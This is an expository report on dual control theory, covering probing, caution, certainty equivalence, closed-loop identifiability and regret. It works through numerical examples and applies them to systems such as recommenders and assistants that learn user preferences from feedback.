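# Learning What Is Wanted While Acting on It, Seen Through Dual Control

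## Acting and learning in one loop, with a two-decision example

Dual control is the branch of control theory that deals with systems whose behaviour the controller does not fully know when it starts to act. It is called dual because each action both moves the system towards a goal and produces an observation from which the controller can learn. The Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum introduced the idea in 1960 with machines in mind, but it also applies to any system that serves people and has to learn what they want from their reactions. A recommender proposes films and records which ones its users watch. A shop sets a price and sees who buys. Developers retrain a language model on readers' judgements of its answers. In each case, the reactions depend on what the system did and determine what it does next.

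### The loop and its vocabulary

In each turn of the loop, the system acts, a person reacts, and the system updates its estimate of what the person wants before acting again. Engineers call this a closed loop, because actions depend on earlier observations and later observations depend on those actions. An opinion poll with a fixed questionnaire is not a closed loop, because no answer changes the next question. The pollster can therefore decide beforehand what the data will cover, whereas in a closed loop the coverage depends on reactions that haven't happened yet.

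A reward function represents what the person wants by giving a score to each outcome or action. Control engineers mostly use a cost instead, which is the reward with its sign flipped, so a good controller keeps it low. The system has no access to the reward function. At best it has a reward model, which is an estimate of the reward function fitted to human feedback. The system's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, possibly at random. Control engineers call this a "feedback controller", and *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) uses the two terms interchangeably.

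Whether the loop can learn the truth depends on the data it generates. An unknown quantity is identifiable from a given kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would single out its true value. Suppose a lamp has separate controls for brightness and warmth, but its software always raises or lowers both by the same amount. The owner's reactions show how the owner likes the combined change, but even unlimited reactions would not reveal the owner's separate tastes for brightness and warmth. The software could learn each taste if it kept varying the controls independently. Control theorists call this condition persistent excitation, meaning that the actions keep varying enough for the data to provide information about every direction of the unknown.

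In linear problems, the test is a matrix, built by multiplying every component of the input by every component at each time step and adding up the results. *Sequential learning and control* (Venkatasubramanian, Köhler and colleagues, 2023) uses this sum to bound the error that remains after an experiment. If some combination of inputs stays at zero throughout, as the difference between the lamp's two controls does, the sum carries no information in that direction. A system's own feedback rule can cause this. The gap does no harm if the owner only ever needs both controls moved together, because the two separate tastes then make no difference to any decision.

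Regret is the total reward a system loses compared with acting on full knowledge from the start. It includes both the losses caused by ignorance and the losses the system accepts in order to learn.

### Learning from comparisons

Much of the feedback that people give to software takes the form of a choice between two options. The usual model of such choices carries the names of the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. If r(a) and r(b) are the rewards of options a and b, then

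P(a preferred to b) = exp(r(a)) / [exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))].

Two options with equal rewards each have a one-half probability of being chosen. An option whose reward is one point higher is chosen 73% of the time, and one whose reward is two points higher is chosen 88% of the time. Fitting a reward model means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable.

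The formula depends only on differences in reward, so adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing observable. Comparisons therefore can't identify the overall level of reward, but this is harmless because the level doesn't affect which option is best. If no chain of comparisons connects two options, the difference between their rewards is also undetermined. This is more serious, because a decision may depend on that difference.

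The pairs shown to people also differ in how informative they are. The information in one comparison about a difference in reward is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the likelier choice. This is 0.25 for evenly matched options, but about 0.0025, a hundredth as much, for options six points apart, because the result is almost certain in advance. If the two answers are identical, each is chosen with probability one half whatever the reward function is, so the comparison gives no information about it. The choice of which pair to show therefore affects what is learned, which makes it a full action in the loop.

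The model assumes that all the choices come from a single reward function, and it cannot represent a person who usually prefers a to b, b to c and c to a.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses comparisons of this kind. Developers fit a reward model to human judgements, then train a language model's policy to score well on it. Most versions add a penalty, called KL regularization, for departing from the reference policy, which is the model as it stood before preference training. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the trained policy's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of the trained policy's probability to the reference policy's.

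### Accidental and deliberate learning

Almost any controller that takes measurements learns something. Feldbaum asked whether it should take that learning into account when choosing its actions. In *Adaptive Dual Control Methods*, Tse (1974) separated "accidental" learning, a by-product of control, from "deliberate" learning through probing, which means departing from the action that looks best now in order to learn. An accidental learner revises its estimate after every observation but chooses each action as though no more observations will follow, while a deliberate learner takes into account that it will see the result and use it. Tse stressed that probing sacrifices some immediate performance, so more of it is not always better.

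The simplest accidental learner follows certainty equivalence, which means it acts as if its current best estimate were true. Most working systems do something similar, with good reason, since it splits a hard problem into estimating and then acting. A small calculation shows how much this split can hurt performance.

### The two-decision example

In *Revisiting Dynamic Programming for Exploration*, a 2025 paper for a Swedish control conference, Wang, Colin and colleagues solved a dual control problem simple enough to follow by hand. They had the operating conditions of an industrial plant in mind and made no claim about people. Reading their unknown as a person's wish is this report's interpretation.

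A device has one setting, u, with zero as the neutral position. Its user wants the setting to be −θ, but the device is not given θ. The loss from a setting is (u + θ)² + θ². The first term is the squared distance from what the user wants. The second does not depend on u, so even perfect knowledge of θ would not remove it. After each setting, the device receives a reaction y = θu + e, where e is random noise with mean zero and variance 1. If the user wants a setting above zero, θ is negative, so a positive u produces a negative y on average and a negative u produces a positive one, which means that y in effect measures complaint. At u = 0, y is only noise.

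The device has two decisions to make and starts with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) belief about θ, centred on 0 with variance v. Under certainty equivalence, it treats its best estimate, θ = 0, as true and sets u = 0. The reaction then does not depend on θ, so the estimate stays at 0 and the second setting is also 0.

To find the best first setting, one works backwards. Suppose that after the first reaction the belief has mean m′ and variance v′. Nothing follows the second decision, so the device can do no better than u = −m′, at an expected cost of m′² + 2v′. It helps to write this as (m′² + v′) + v′. The bracket is the expected value of θ² according to the later belief, and no experiment can shift that on average: weighted over all the reactions that might come, it equals the expected value of θ² today, which is v. Wang, Li and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for A Linear-Gaussian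 Dual Control Problem*, proved the same identity for any number of unknowns. What the first action can change is the remaining v′, and the standard rule for updating a Gaussian belief gives

v′ = v / (1 + vu²).

Equivalently, the inverse of the variance rises by u². The amount the device learns does not depend on the direction of the move or on how the user reacts.

The first decision has an expected cost of u² + 2v, which brings the total for both decisions to u² + v/(1 + vu²) + 3v. Only the first two terms of the total depend on u. With v = 4, those two terms add up to the following.

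| First setting u | Extra cost now, u² | Variance left, 4/(1 + 4u²) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 2.25 |
| 0.87 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.24 | 4.24 |

The best choice is u² = 0.75, a setting of about 0.87 in either direction. The device doesn't know which direction the user wants, so half the time it moves the setting further from what the user wants. Suppose θ is 2, so the user wants −2, and the device tries +0.87. The reaction will average about 1.73, the new estimate of θ will average 1.5, and the second setting will be around −1.5, rather than the 0 it would have been without the probe.

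Regret is measured against a fully informed device, whose expected cost over the two decisions would be 2v = 8. The expected cost is 16 under certainty equivalence and 13.75 with the best probe, so probing cuts expected regret from 8 to 5.75. Most of the regret remains because the device has only one decision left in which to use what it learned from the first.

With two decisions, probing is worthwhile only if v exceeds 1, because near zero each unit of u² adds 1 to the loss and removes v² units of variance. Above that threshold, the best u² is (v − 1)/v. At or below it, the best u² is 0, so certainty equivalence is optimal. The threshold falls when more decisions lie ahead. With ten decisions in all, a single probe that informs the other nine is better than staying at zero whenever v exceeds one third. Prescott (1972), in *The Multi-Period Control Problem Under Uncertainty*, had already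 found for the same kind of model that experimentation becomes important when uncertainty about the parameter is large. Even then, an optimal learner may not learn the parameter completely, as in some of the discounted problems in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters* (Easley and Kiefer, 1988), where the benefit of complete learning does not justify the loss.

The example makes certainty equivalence look worse than it often is, for two reasons. First, the starting estimate is exactly zero. If the belief is centred on θ = 1, again with variance 4, a certainty-equivalent device sets −1 and learns a good deal by accident, ending with a variance of 0.8. The best first setting is then about −1.33, and using it instead of −1 lowers the relevant part of the expected cost only from 0.80 to 0.60. Second, the device never observes the cost. If it received even a noisy reading of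 (u + θ)² + θ², a setting of 0 would reveal something about how large θ is, though not its sign. How much a system must probe depends heavily on what people's reactions reveal when it does nothing unusual.

### Caution pulls the other way

Uncertainty can also be a reason to act less. In the example, the unknown is added to the setting in the cost, so a larger move is no riskier than a smaller one. When the unknown instead multiplies the action in the outcome, larger actions have more variable results, so a controller that accounts for the uncertainty acts less, which control theorists call caution.

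Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, split the expected cost of a first action into a deterministic part, a caution term and a probing term, and watched the last two compete. Their test system had one state, to be kept near zero over two periods, and an input whose strength b the controller did not know. At the final step, where learning has no further use, the optimal input is

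u = −b̂(ax + c) / (r + b̂² + s).

Here b̂ is the estimate of b, s is its variance, x is the current state, a and c are known constants of the system, and r is the penalty on effort. Because the variance is in the denominator, the controller acts less strongly when b is more uncertain.

Bar-Shalom and Tse compared the methods in seven cases, estimating the costs from 10,000 simulated runs for each. In the first case, where the estimate of b was −0.5, certainty equivalence gave a first input of 2.53, with an average cost of 18.16. The best first input was 1.63, with an average cost of 17.23. Caution had the stronger effect there, and the best first input was smaller than the certainty-equivalent one in five of the seven cases. The fourth case resembles the two-decision example. The estimate of b was zero, so certainty equivalence applied no input and learned nothing, at a cost of 24.10. Three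 more elaborate methods also gave a first input of zero. The best first input was 1.67, with a cost of 17.60. Bar-Shalom and Tse's own approximate dual controller gave 2.40, which was too large but still reduced the cost to 18.70. However, an approximate dual controller is not guaranteed to beat a method that ignores future learning, and in another case theirs did worse than one (15.07 against 14.55).

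When a cautious controller doesn't probe, its small inputs bring little information. If the system is also changing, uncertainty grows and the controller can become even more cautious. The lecture notes in DTU Compute's *Stochastic Adaptive Control* (2023) call the result "turn-off" and advise against cautious controllers for systems whose parameters vary over time.

### When the best guess is good enough

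Certainty equivalence is older than dual control and came from economics. Theil (1957), in *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning*, showed that under certain conditions a planner who maximises expected utility over several periods takes the same first step as one who replaces every uncertain quantity with its mean. In his contribution to *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, Theil credited the original theorem to Herbert Simon, who published a paper on planning with a quadratic criterion in *Econometrica* in 1956.

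Engineers know the result best from the linear-quadratic-Gaussian problem, in which the dynamics are linear and known, the cost is quadratic and the noise is Gaussian. The controller is unsure of the system's present state but knows how the system responds. An example is a heater of known power in a room with a poor thermometer. Turning the heater up raises the true and estimated temperatures by the same amount, so the error in the estimate doesn't change. Since no action can improve the estimate, there is nothing to gain by probing, and acting on the best estimate is exactly optimal.

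The device example becomes a problem of this kind if the reaction changes from y = θu + e to y = θ + e. The user then states the wish with the same amount of noise at every setting, so the remaining variance is v/(1 + v) for every u, and certainty equivalence loses nothing. The loss in the original version therefore comes from the product θu, which makes the strength of the signal depend on the action.

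A 1974 theorem by Bar-Shalom and Tse covers a wider class of problems, with linear dynamics and quadratic cost but almost any kind of measurement. It ties certainty equivalence to the absence of a "dual effect", meaning that past actions do not influence how uncertain the estimate is. For decades control theorists took the two conditions to be equivalent, but Derpich and Yüksel (2022), in *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited*, found an error in half of the proof. Certainty equivalence is optimal when actions do not affect future uncertainty, but it can also be optimal when they do. Their counterexample uses a sensor that reports only whether the state is above or below zero, and only at every other step. Actions affect what this sensor reveals, but it reveals most when the state is equally likely to lie on either side of zero, and the certainty-equivalent action of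 zero already brings that about.

Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, looked for such coincidences in the model y = θu + e. The action always affects the remaining variance in this model, so the classical condition fails. They asked instead whether reducing the variance changes the expected future cost. For a future cost of the form m² + λP, where m and P are the mean and variance of the next belief, more information lowers the expected cost when λ is above 1, raises it when λ is below 1, and has no effect when λ = 1. In the two-decision example the future cost is m′² + 2v′, so λ = 2 and each unit of variance that the first action removes lowers the expected future cost by one unit. Certainty equivalence can therefore be right even when actions reduce uncertainty, provided that the reduction does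 not change the expected future cost.

### The exact solution and its substitutes

Working backwards from the last decision, as above, is called dynamic programming. Feldbaum used it to show that an optimal balance between acting and learning exists in principle and follows from a single recursion. At each step, the optimal action minimises the immediate cost plus the expected cost of all later steps, given the belief that results from that action.

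This is hard to carry out. When the starting estimate m is not zero, the best first setting in the two-decision problem solves (u + m)(1 + vu²)² = v²u. This is a fifth-degree equation, and no general formula exists for solving those. A third decision would require averaging the solution over every possible reaction and then minimising again. The conference paper therefore treats two decisions as the most one can solve exactly, even with a single unknown.

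More unknowns make the calculation much harder. A Gaussian belief about ten quantities has ten means and 55 variances and covariances, and a table with only ten values for each of these 65 numbers would need 10⁶⁵ entries. If the belief is not Gaussian, there may be no short list of numbers that describes it, and the calculation then has to use the entire history of actions and observations.

Control engineers therefore use approximations. Many of these, according to *Adaptive dual control* (Wittenmark, 2002), start with a cautious controller and add some form of active probing. The Swedish conference paper applies the two-decision solution again at every step. Over ten decisions, this did encouragingly well against five established strategies, but the paper cautions that none of these approximations is consistently best over long horizons. A closely related method in machine learning is the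 exploration bonus, an extra reward for actions whose results are still uncertain. *Exploration Bonuses and Dual Control* (Dayan and Sejnowski, 1996) derives it from a form of dual control.

A few cases do have explicit solutions. In *Minimax Optimal Adaptive Control for Systems on Cones*, Rantzer (2025) guarded against the worst case instead of averaging over a prior belief, and obtained exact answers for certain problems. In *Minimax optimal dual control* (2026), he gave an explicit controller for linear systems with a single input whose effect is unknown even in sign. The controller adds a random component to its input while the data are insufficient, and reduces to certainty equivalence once they suffice. In his simulation of an unstable system, it did nothing for the first three steps because exploring was not yet worthwhile, then randomised its input for one step, which was enough to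 identify the unknown effect.

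## A regulator that learns only from its own feedback

The device in the two-decision example learned nothing while its setting stayed at zero. A regulator, which is a controller that holds some quantity near a target, can keep moving and still leave a gap in what it learns, because all its movements follow one rule. The simplest case has one state x, measured as the distance from the target, and one input u:

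x′ = ax + bu + noise.

Here x′ is the state one step later, a is the factor by which a disturbance grows or shrinks each step without control, b is the strength of the input, and the noise has mean zero and variance 1. The regulator measures x exactly but starts without the values of a and b. It applies the input u = −kx, where k is called the gain.

### What the data fix

Putting the rule into the equation gives x′ = (a − bk)x + noise. However long the regulator runs, its records fix the single coefficient a − bk and nothing else about a and b. If b is larger by any amount δ and a is larger by kδ, the coefficient stays the same:

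(a + kδ) − (b + δ)k = a − bk.

With k = 0.618, for instance, the pairs (1, 1) and (1.618, 2) both give 0.382. Under this gain the two processes' records look alike, even though without control a disturbance would persist in the first and grow by 62% a step in the second.

Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1976), in *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop*, used the same example to clear up a confusion among engineers. Safety or production needs often prevent them from switching off a plant's regulator for an experiment, and some common methods failed on data collected with the regulator running. The ambiguity remains even when k is known, but knowing a from some other source removes it.

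The input u in this example never stops varying, since noise keeps disturbing x, but x accounts for all of that variation. DTU Compute lists this among the pitfalls of closed-loop experiments, noting that too simple a controller can make an experiment uninformative even when the input itself is persistently exciting.

Some methods produce a wrong answer instead of an ambiguous one. If an engineer correlates input with output without requiring causes to come before effects, the estimate of the system's response is actually the inverse of the regulator's own rule. Adding an outside signal to the loop moves the estimate towards the true response, but only in proportion to the signal's power relative to the noise. In a system that serves people, the equivalent error would be to mistake the system's own habits for the user's preferences.

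### Remedies from the 1970s

Gustavsson and his co-authors' main theorem covers linear systems with any number of inputs and outputs. The regulator may switch among several linear rules, add an outside signal, or do both. If the loop contains some delay and the engineer fits the model by minimising its one-step prediction errors, the theorem gives an exact condition under which unlimited data identify the process uniquely.

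An outside signal is the most dependable remedy. If the regulator applies u = −kx + v, where v is random and unrelated to x, the input is no longer just a multiple of x, so the data determine a and b separately. With one such signal for each input, this works for any feedback rule.

Switching between feedback rules can distinguish the two processes without an outside signal. At k = 0.618, both have a coefficient of 0.382, but at k = 0.5 the coefficient is 0.5 for (1, 1) and 0.618 for (1.618, 2). Two gains give two equations for the two unknowns. When a system has as many inputs as outputs, two suitably different regulators are enough, so long as each runs for a lasting share of the time. The 1976 paper recommends switching where an extra signal would disturb production too much, since it may be easier to find two acceptable regulators than one that is nearly optimal.

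A single fixed rule can also be enough to identify the system if the rule is complex enough. Söderström, Gustavsson and Ljung (1975), in *Identifiability conditions for linear systems operating in closed loop*, derived necessary and sufficient conditions for identifying a system with one input and one output under noise-free linear feedback and no outside signal. Suppose the regulator also reacts to the previous state, so that u = −kx − hx₋₁. The next state then depends on x with coefficient a − bk and on x₋₁ with coefficient −bh. Since h and k are known, we can calculate b from the second coefficient and then a from the first. An extra step of delay between input and effect also makes a and b identifiable, even with a purely proportional rule.

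Unlike the others, this last remedy requires the engineer to know how many past states the process itself depends on. If x₋₁ might affect x′ directly, the coefficient on x₋₁ mixes that effect with −bh and the ambiguity returns. Gustavsson and colleagues stressed that nobody can check this afterwards from the same data, because the competing models produce the same relation between input and output. A good fit is therefore no evidence that the experiment was informative.

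Engineers also suspected that closed-loop data would give poor estimates even where the data were sufficient in theory. Gustavsson and colleagues replied that a fair comparison sets the same limit on output variation for each experiment. For a first-order process under such a limit, they found that both tight feedback with added noise and switching between two gains, each used half the time, reached the best attainable accuracy. Except in a degenerate case, no signal applied without feedback could match them. As a rule of thumb, they suggested first using feedback to reduce the output's variation as far as possible, then adding a perturbation until the variation reaches the limit. The journal version, *Identification of processes in closed loop* (Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström, 1977), concludes more generally that optimal inputs may well require feedback.

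They tried this at sea on a loaded supertanker, estimating how its heading responds to the rudder. One experiment ran for 78 minutes without feedback, and the other for 59 minutes with a proportional regulator and an added rudder disturbance. The two models were similar and about equally accurate, but the ship's heading varied about a quarter as much with the regulator.

### When the ambiguity matters

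Suppose first that the only goal is to keep x small. The best gain is then k = a/b, which makes the coefficient a − bk zero, so that each disturbance disappears after one step. Every pair that the data cannot separate from the true one at this gain has the form (a + kδ, b + δ), and since a = kb,

(a + kδ)/(b + δ) = k(b + δ)/(b + δ) = k.

All these processes have the same best gain. The regulator never learns a or b separately, but it needs only their ratio. Under certainty equivalence, it chooses the gain so that, by its estimates, no part of x carries over to the next step. If the gain is not a/b, some of x does carry over, and the error is visible in the data. Aiming for no carryover is called minimum-variance control, and Kumar and Praly (1986) cite a proof by Becker, Kumar and Wei that an adaptive version converges to the optimal rule.

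The result changes when effort also has a cost. If the regulator minimises the long-run average of x² + u², the best gain satisfies

k = bPc, with c = a − bk and P = (1 + k²)/(1 − c²).

P is the average cost per step. The left side of the equation is the marginal cost of a slightly stronger input, and the right side is the resulting reduction in later cost. Two processes that look alike under a gain k share k, c and P but differ in b. Both can satisfy the condition only if c is zero, which is the minimum-variance case.

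For (1, 1), P is 1.618 and bPc is 0.618, so the best gain is 0.618. For (1.618, 2), bPc at the same gain is 1.236. Because the input is twice as strong, using slightly more of it reduces future cost by twice as much as it adds to the current cost, and the best gain is about 0.70. A regulator that wrongly estimates (1, 1) has an average cost of 1.618 per step, when 1.564 is possible. The loss is only about 3%, but more data from the same rule will never remove it.

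A regulator can hold a false model indefinitely if the model correctly predicts what happens under its own best rule. Polderman proved in *On the Necessity of Identifying the True Parameter in Adaptive LQ Control* (1986) that, for linear systems with quadratic costs that include effort, such a model generically leads to the wrong rule. Many other false models lead to the optimal rule, but they generically mispredict what happens under it, so the regulator would not keep them.

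The errors that can persist are pessimistic ones, in which the regulator believes the lowest achievable cost is higher than it really is. If the truth is (1.618, 2) and the regulator believes (1, 1), it uses k = 0.618, expects a coefficient of 0.382 and observes 0.382. In the reverse case it uses 0.70, expects about 0.22 and observes about 0.30, so the data contradict its belief. Campi and Kumar (1998), in *Adaptive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, explain that a self-confirming estimate correctly predicts the cost the regulator incurs, and that this cost cannot be below the minimum for the true system.

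Their remedy changes the estimator and adds no noise to the input. It adds to the squared prediction errors a small term that favours models with lower optimal costs. The term's weight grows without limit, but more slowly than the logarithm of time, so it decides between models that fit almost equally well without overriding clear evidence. In the example it would favour (1.618, 2), and if that model were wrong, the next data would show it. Campi and Kumar proved that this controller reaches the optimal long-run average cost if the true parameters lie inside a known bounded set. But a long-run average is a poor measure of how much the regulator loses while it learns.

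Whether a poorly learned parameter matters can depend on small details of the system. *Statistical Learning Theory for Control* (Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues, 2022) describes a chain of three states in which the input affects the first only through a weak link, so one coefficient is very hard to estimate. If the first state dies out by itself, the system stays stable without any input, and keeping it stable doesn't require knowing the coefficient. If the first state persists, a controller must learn at least the coefficient's sign to stabilise the system.

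### The price of telling two processes apart

To tell two confusable processes apart, the regulator has to depart from its rule, u = −kx. For a process (a, b) and its double (a + kδ, b + δ), the predicted next states differ by δ(u + kx), which is zero when the regulator follows the rule. The information that separates them is therefore proportional to the sum of the squared departures u + kx. Each departure from the best rule also adds (b²P + 1)(u + kx)² to the loss, by a formula that Tsiamis and colleagues use to explain regret. Because the information and the loss depend on the same squares, a regulator already at the best rule can't gain the information without a proportional loss.

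Suppose the true values are (1.618, 2) and the regulator, while using k = 0.618, randomly adds or subtracts 0.1 from each input. This raises the average cost by about 0.075 a step. After 1,000 steps, the extra cost is 75 and the two processes are a little over three standard errors apart. Correcting the gain then saves 0.054 a step, which offsets the extra cost after roughly another 1,400 steps.

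A regulator that runs for T steps can do better by perturbing less as it learns. If the perturbation at step t has size t^(−α), it adds about t^(−2α) to the regret at that step, and the squared error in the estimated gain falls as t^(2α−1). A larger α makes the first term smaller and the second larger. They balance at α = 1/4, where both are t^(−1/2), and adding up over T steps gives regret of order √T. If the best rule were informative by itself, no perturbation would be necessary, the squared error would fall as 1/t and regret would grow only as log T. After a million steps, ignoring constants, √T is 1,000 and log T is about 14.

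No algorithm can improve on the √T rate when a and b are both unknown and effort is penalized. Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, proved this by building families of confusable processes like those above. For any algorithm and any sufficiently non-degenerate process, there is a nearby process on which regret is at least of order √(m²nT), up to logarithmic factors, where m is the number of inputs and n the number of states. This refuted a conjecture that logarithmic regret was possible. They also showed that certainty equivalence with added random noise attains the bound, so more elaborate exploration cannot improve the dependence on T, m or n. The remaining constants can still be very large, and Tsiamis and colleagues describe systems whose regret grows exponentially with the number of states.

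Logarithmic regret is possible where the gap is absent or harmless, as in minimum-variance control, linear regulation with b already known, and prediction without control. If past inputs always lay in one direction and future inputs will too, a forecaster doesn't need to know what would happen in other directions. Accurate forecasts of people's reactions are therefore weak evidence that a system could choose well among actions it has never taken.

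Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Nonlinear Control*, extended the distinction to systems that depend smoothly, but not linearly, on their unknowns. If data from the optimal policy would be informative about every unknown, their algorithm explores for an initial period and then follows certainty equivalence with no added noise, and its regret grows as a power of the logarithm of the number of episodes. Otherwise they obtain a square-root rate. In simulations of a two-dimensional system over 3,000 episodes, regret followed the predicted pattern. In a second test, balancing a pole on a cart, performance quickly approached that of a controller trained on the true dynamics, but regret did not show the same clear logarithmic growth. The condition is difficult to check in practice because it concerns the optimal policy, which the learner does not yet have. The paper leaves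 to future work an algorithm that would detect whether the condition holds. The same two rates apply to sellers who learn demand by setting prices.

### The same algebra for a person's approval

These results concern ships, plants and simulated machines, and applying them to preferences is an inference. The algebra needs little change. Suppose a music player chooses a boost in volume, f1, and a boost in bass, f2, and the listener's approval is

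θ1·f1 + θ2·f2 + noise,

again with noise of variance 1. The player always sets f2 = 2·f1. Approval is then (θ1 + 2θ2)f1 plus noise, and the ratings fix only the sum θ1 + 2θ2. If the sum is 5, the weights could be (3, 1), for a listener who likes bass, (5, 0), for one who is indifferent to it, or (7, −1), for one who dislikes it. All three fit every rating equally well.

Asking for comparisons instead of ratings doesn't help. If both options have twice as much bass boost as volume boost, the difference between them does too, so a choice between them depends on the same sum.

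The matrix test from the lamp example also measures the gap. At f1 = 1 and f2 = 2, each rating adds the following to the information matrix.

| | f1 | f2 |
|---|---|---|
| f1 | 1 | 2 |
| f2 | 2 | 4 |

The eigenvalues of this matrix are 5 and 0, and each gives the information per rating in one direction. The eigenvalue 5 corresponds to the direction (1, 2), along which the sum changes fastest. The eigenvalue 0 corresponds to (2, −1), which is the step from (3, 1) to (5, 0) and from (5, 0) to (7, −1). More ratings multiply both eigenvalues by the same number, so the second stays at 0.

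Excitation is persistent if, for some window length, the matrix summed over every window of that length has all its eigenvalues between two fixed positive numbers. This is the standard definition, given by Brüggemann and Bitmead (2020) in *Forward-looking persistent excitation in model predictive control*. A single early experiment does not meet it, and neither does the fading perturbation that achieves √T regret. That perturbation is enough to learn a fixed unknown, but the information it provides per window shrinks towards zero, so it would not be enough to track a changing one. Brüggemann and Bitmead meet the definition by making the controller follow a small repeating pattern around its target, so the state settles near the target but never comes to rest on it.

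If the player keeps f1 = 1 and sets f2 to 1.9 or 2.1 with equal probability, the average of f2² rises from 4 to 4.01, and the eigenvalues become 5.008 and 0.002. The weights are now identifiable, but the ratings give about 2,500 times less information about the weak direction than about the strong one, so its standard error is 50 times as large. After 1,000 ratings, the player knows the sum θ1 + 2θ2 to within about 0.03, but θ2 only to within about 0.3. Larger variations in f2 quickly narrow this difference.

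| Variation in f2 | Smallest eigenvalue | Largest divided by smallest | Ratings for a standard error of 0.1 in θ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | – | impossible |
| ±0.1 | 0.002 | 2,508 | 10,000 |
| ±0.5 | 0.048 | 108 | 400 |
| ±1 | 0.172 | 34 | 100 |

The regulator's other remedies carry over in part. Switching between rules means using equal boosts on some days. If those ratings give θ1 + θ2 = 4 and the usual ones give θ1 + 2θ2 = 5, the weights must be (3, 1). Feedback that reacts to earlier ratings helps only if it changes the ratio between the two boosts, because scaling both together keeps the player on the same line. Knowing a in advance corresponds to learning one of the weights from another source, for example by asking the listener about bass. The same algebra applies when x stands for a taste that the system's own choices change.

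As with the lamp, the gap does no harm if the two controls always move together. If the player can instead set them separately, and boosting carries a penalty of (f1² + f2²)/2 for distortion and power, the best settings are f1 = θ1 and f2 = θ2, so the weights matter individually. Varying f2 by ±s then adds a penalty of s²/2 per rating, and estimating θ2 to a standard error of 0.1 takes 100/s² ratings. The total added penalty is 50 for any s, so smaller variations only spread it over a longer time.

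In this example, a certainty-equivalent player would correct most wrong beliefs without deliberately varying the settings. If it adopted the weights (5, 0), it would remove the bass boost, the ratings would no longer match its forecast, and it would revise the weights. The exception is (1, 2), the only pair on the line whose best settings keep f2 = 2·f1. A player that believes the weights are (1, 2) sets the boosts to 1 and 2 and expects an approval of 5. A listener whose true weights are (3, 1) also gives it 5 on average, so the player has no reason to revise its belief. It achieves 2.5 after costs, but would achieve 5 with boosts of 3 and 1.

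## A learner that settles on the wrong wish and stops learning

The music player example assumed a belief in the weights (1, 2), which the player then had no reason to revise. A learner that starts undecided can also reach such a belief through a little bad luck early on. Incomplete learning means settling for good on a wrong estimate because the chosen actions never produce evidence against it. Keskin and Zeevi (2017), in *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control*, trace the term to a 1974 article by the economist Michael Rothschild. Two hypotheses and two actions are enough to show how it happens.

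### Formal or casual replies

Suppose an assistant can reply to a user formally or casually, and the user approves or disapproves of each reply. The assistant considers two hypotheses, which give the following probabilities of approval.

| Hypothesis | Formal reply | Casual reply | Better style |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user likes casual replies (true) | 0.6 | 0.9 | casual |
| The user dislikes casual replies (false) | 0.6 | 0.4 | formal |

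The assistant learns by maximum likelihood. After each reaction, it adopts the hypothesis that makes the recorded reactions more probable, then uses the style that is better under that hypothesis. At the start the two hypotheses are tied, and it tries a casual reply.

The evidence is the ratio of the false hypothesis's likelihood to the true one's, which starts at 1. Each user approval of a casual reply multiplies the ratio by 0.4/0.9, or 4/9, and each disapproval multiplies it by 0.6/0.1, or 6. One disapproval outweighs two approvals (6 × 16/81 is about 1.19) but not three (6 × 64/729 is about 0.53). If the user disapproves of any of the first three casual replies, the ratio rises above 1 and the assistant switches to formal replies. The chance of this is 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%.

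Runs that begin with three approvals can still go wrong later. When the user really likes casual replies, the expected value of the ratio after the next casual reply is 0.9 × 4/9 + 0.1 × 6 = 1 times its present value. A quantity with this property that can't become negative has at most a 1/k chance of ever reaching k times its current value. After three approvals the ratio is 64/729, so the chance that it climbs back to 1 is at most 64/729. These runs make up 72.9% of the total, so they add at most 6.4 percentage points to the share of runs that end with formal replies. That share is therefore between 27% and 34%, and counting the possible sequences gives about 30%.

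Once the assistant has switched to formal replies, it never switches back. Both hypotheses predict 60% approval for formal replies, so new reactions leave the ratio unchanged. The user approves of 60% of the replies, as the assistant expects, when 90% was possible. Each such run loses 0.3 approvals per round from then on, and the average loss over all runs is about 0.09 per round.

The assistant would soon correct the opposite mistake, which is believing that the user likes casual replies when they don't. It would keep sending casual replies and see 40% approval where it expected 90%. Its odds that the user dislikes them would roughly double, on average, with each reply.

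### What the estimates converge to

Borkar and Varaiya (1979), in *Adaptive control of Markov chains, I*, proved a general theorem about learners of this type. A controlled Markov chain moves between states with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. In the example, the state can be the user's latest reaction. The controller has a fixed policy for each of a finite list of candidate parameters, which includes the true one, θ₀. At every step it finds the maximum-likelihood estimate and applies that candidate's policy.

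The theorem states that the estimate converges to some parameter θ* for which

p(i, j, φ(i, θ*), θ*) = p(i, j, φ(i, θ*), θ₀) for all states i and j.

Here φ(i, θ*) is the action that the policy for θ* takes in state i, and p is the probability of moving from i to j. The left side is the probability that the estimate predicts under its own policy, and the right side is the true probability under that policy. The controller therefore ends up predicting its own closed loop correctly. The equation doesn't constrain predictions for actions that the policy doesn't take, so the policy need not be the best one for θ₀. The limit can also differ from run to run, as it does in the example. *Identification and adaptive control of Markov chains* (Borkar and Varaiya, 1982) extended the analysis to countably many states and to infinite, suitably bounded sets of parameters.

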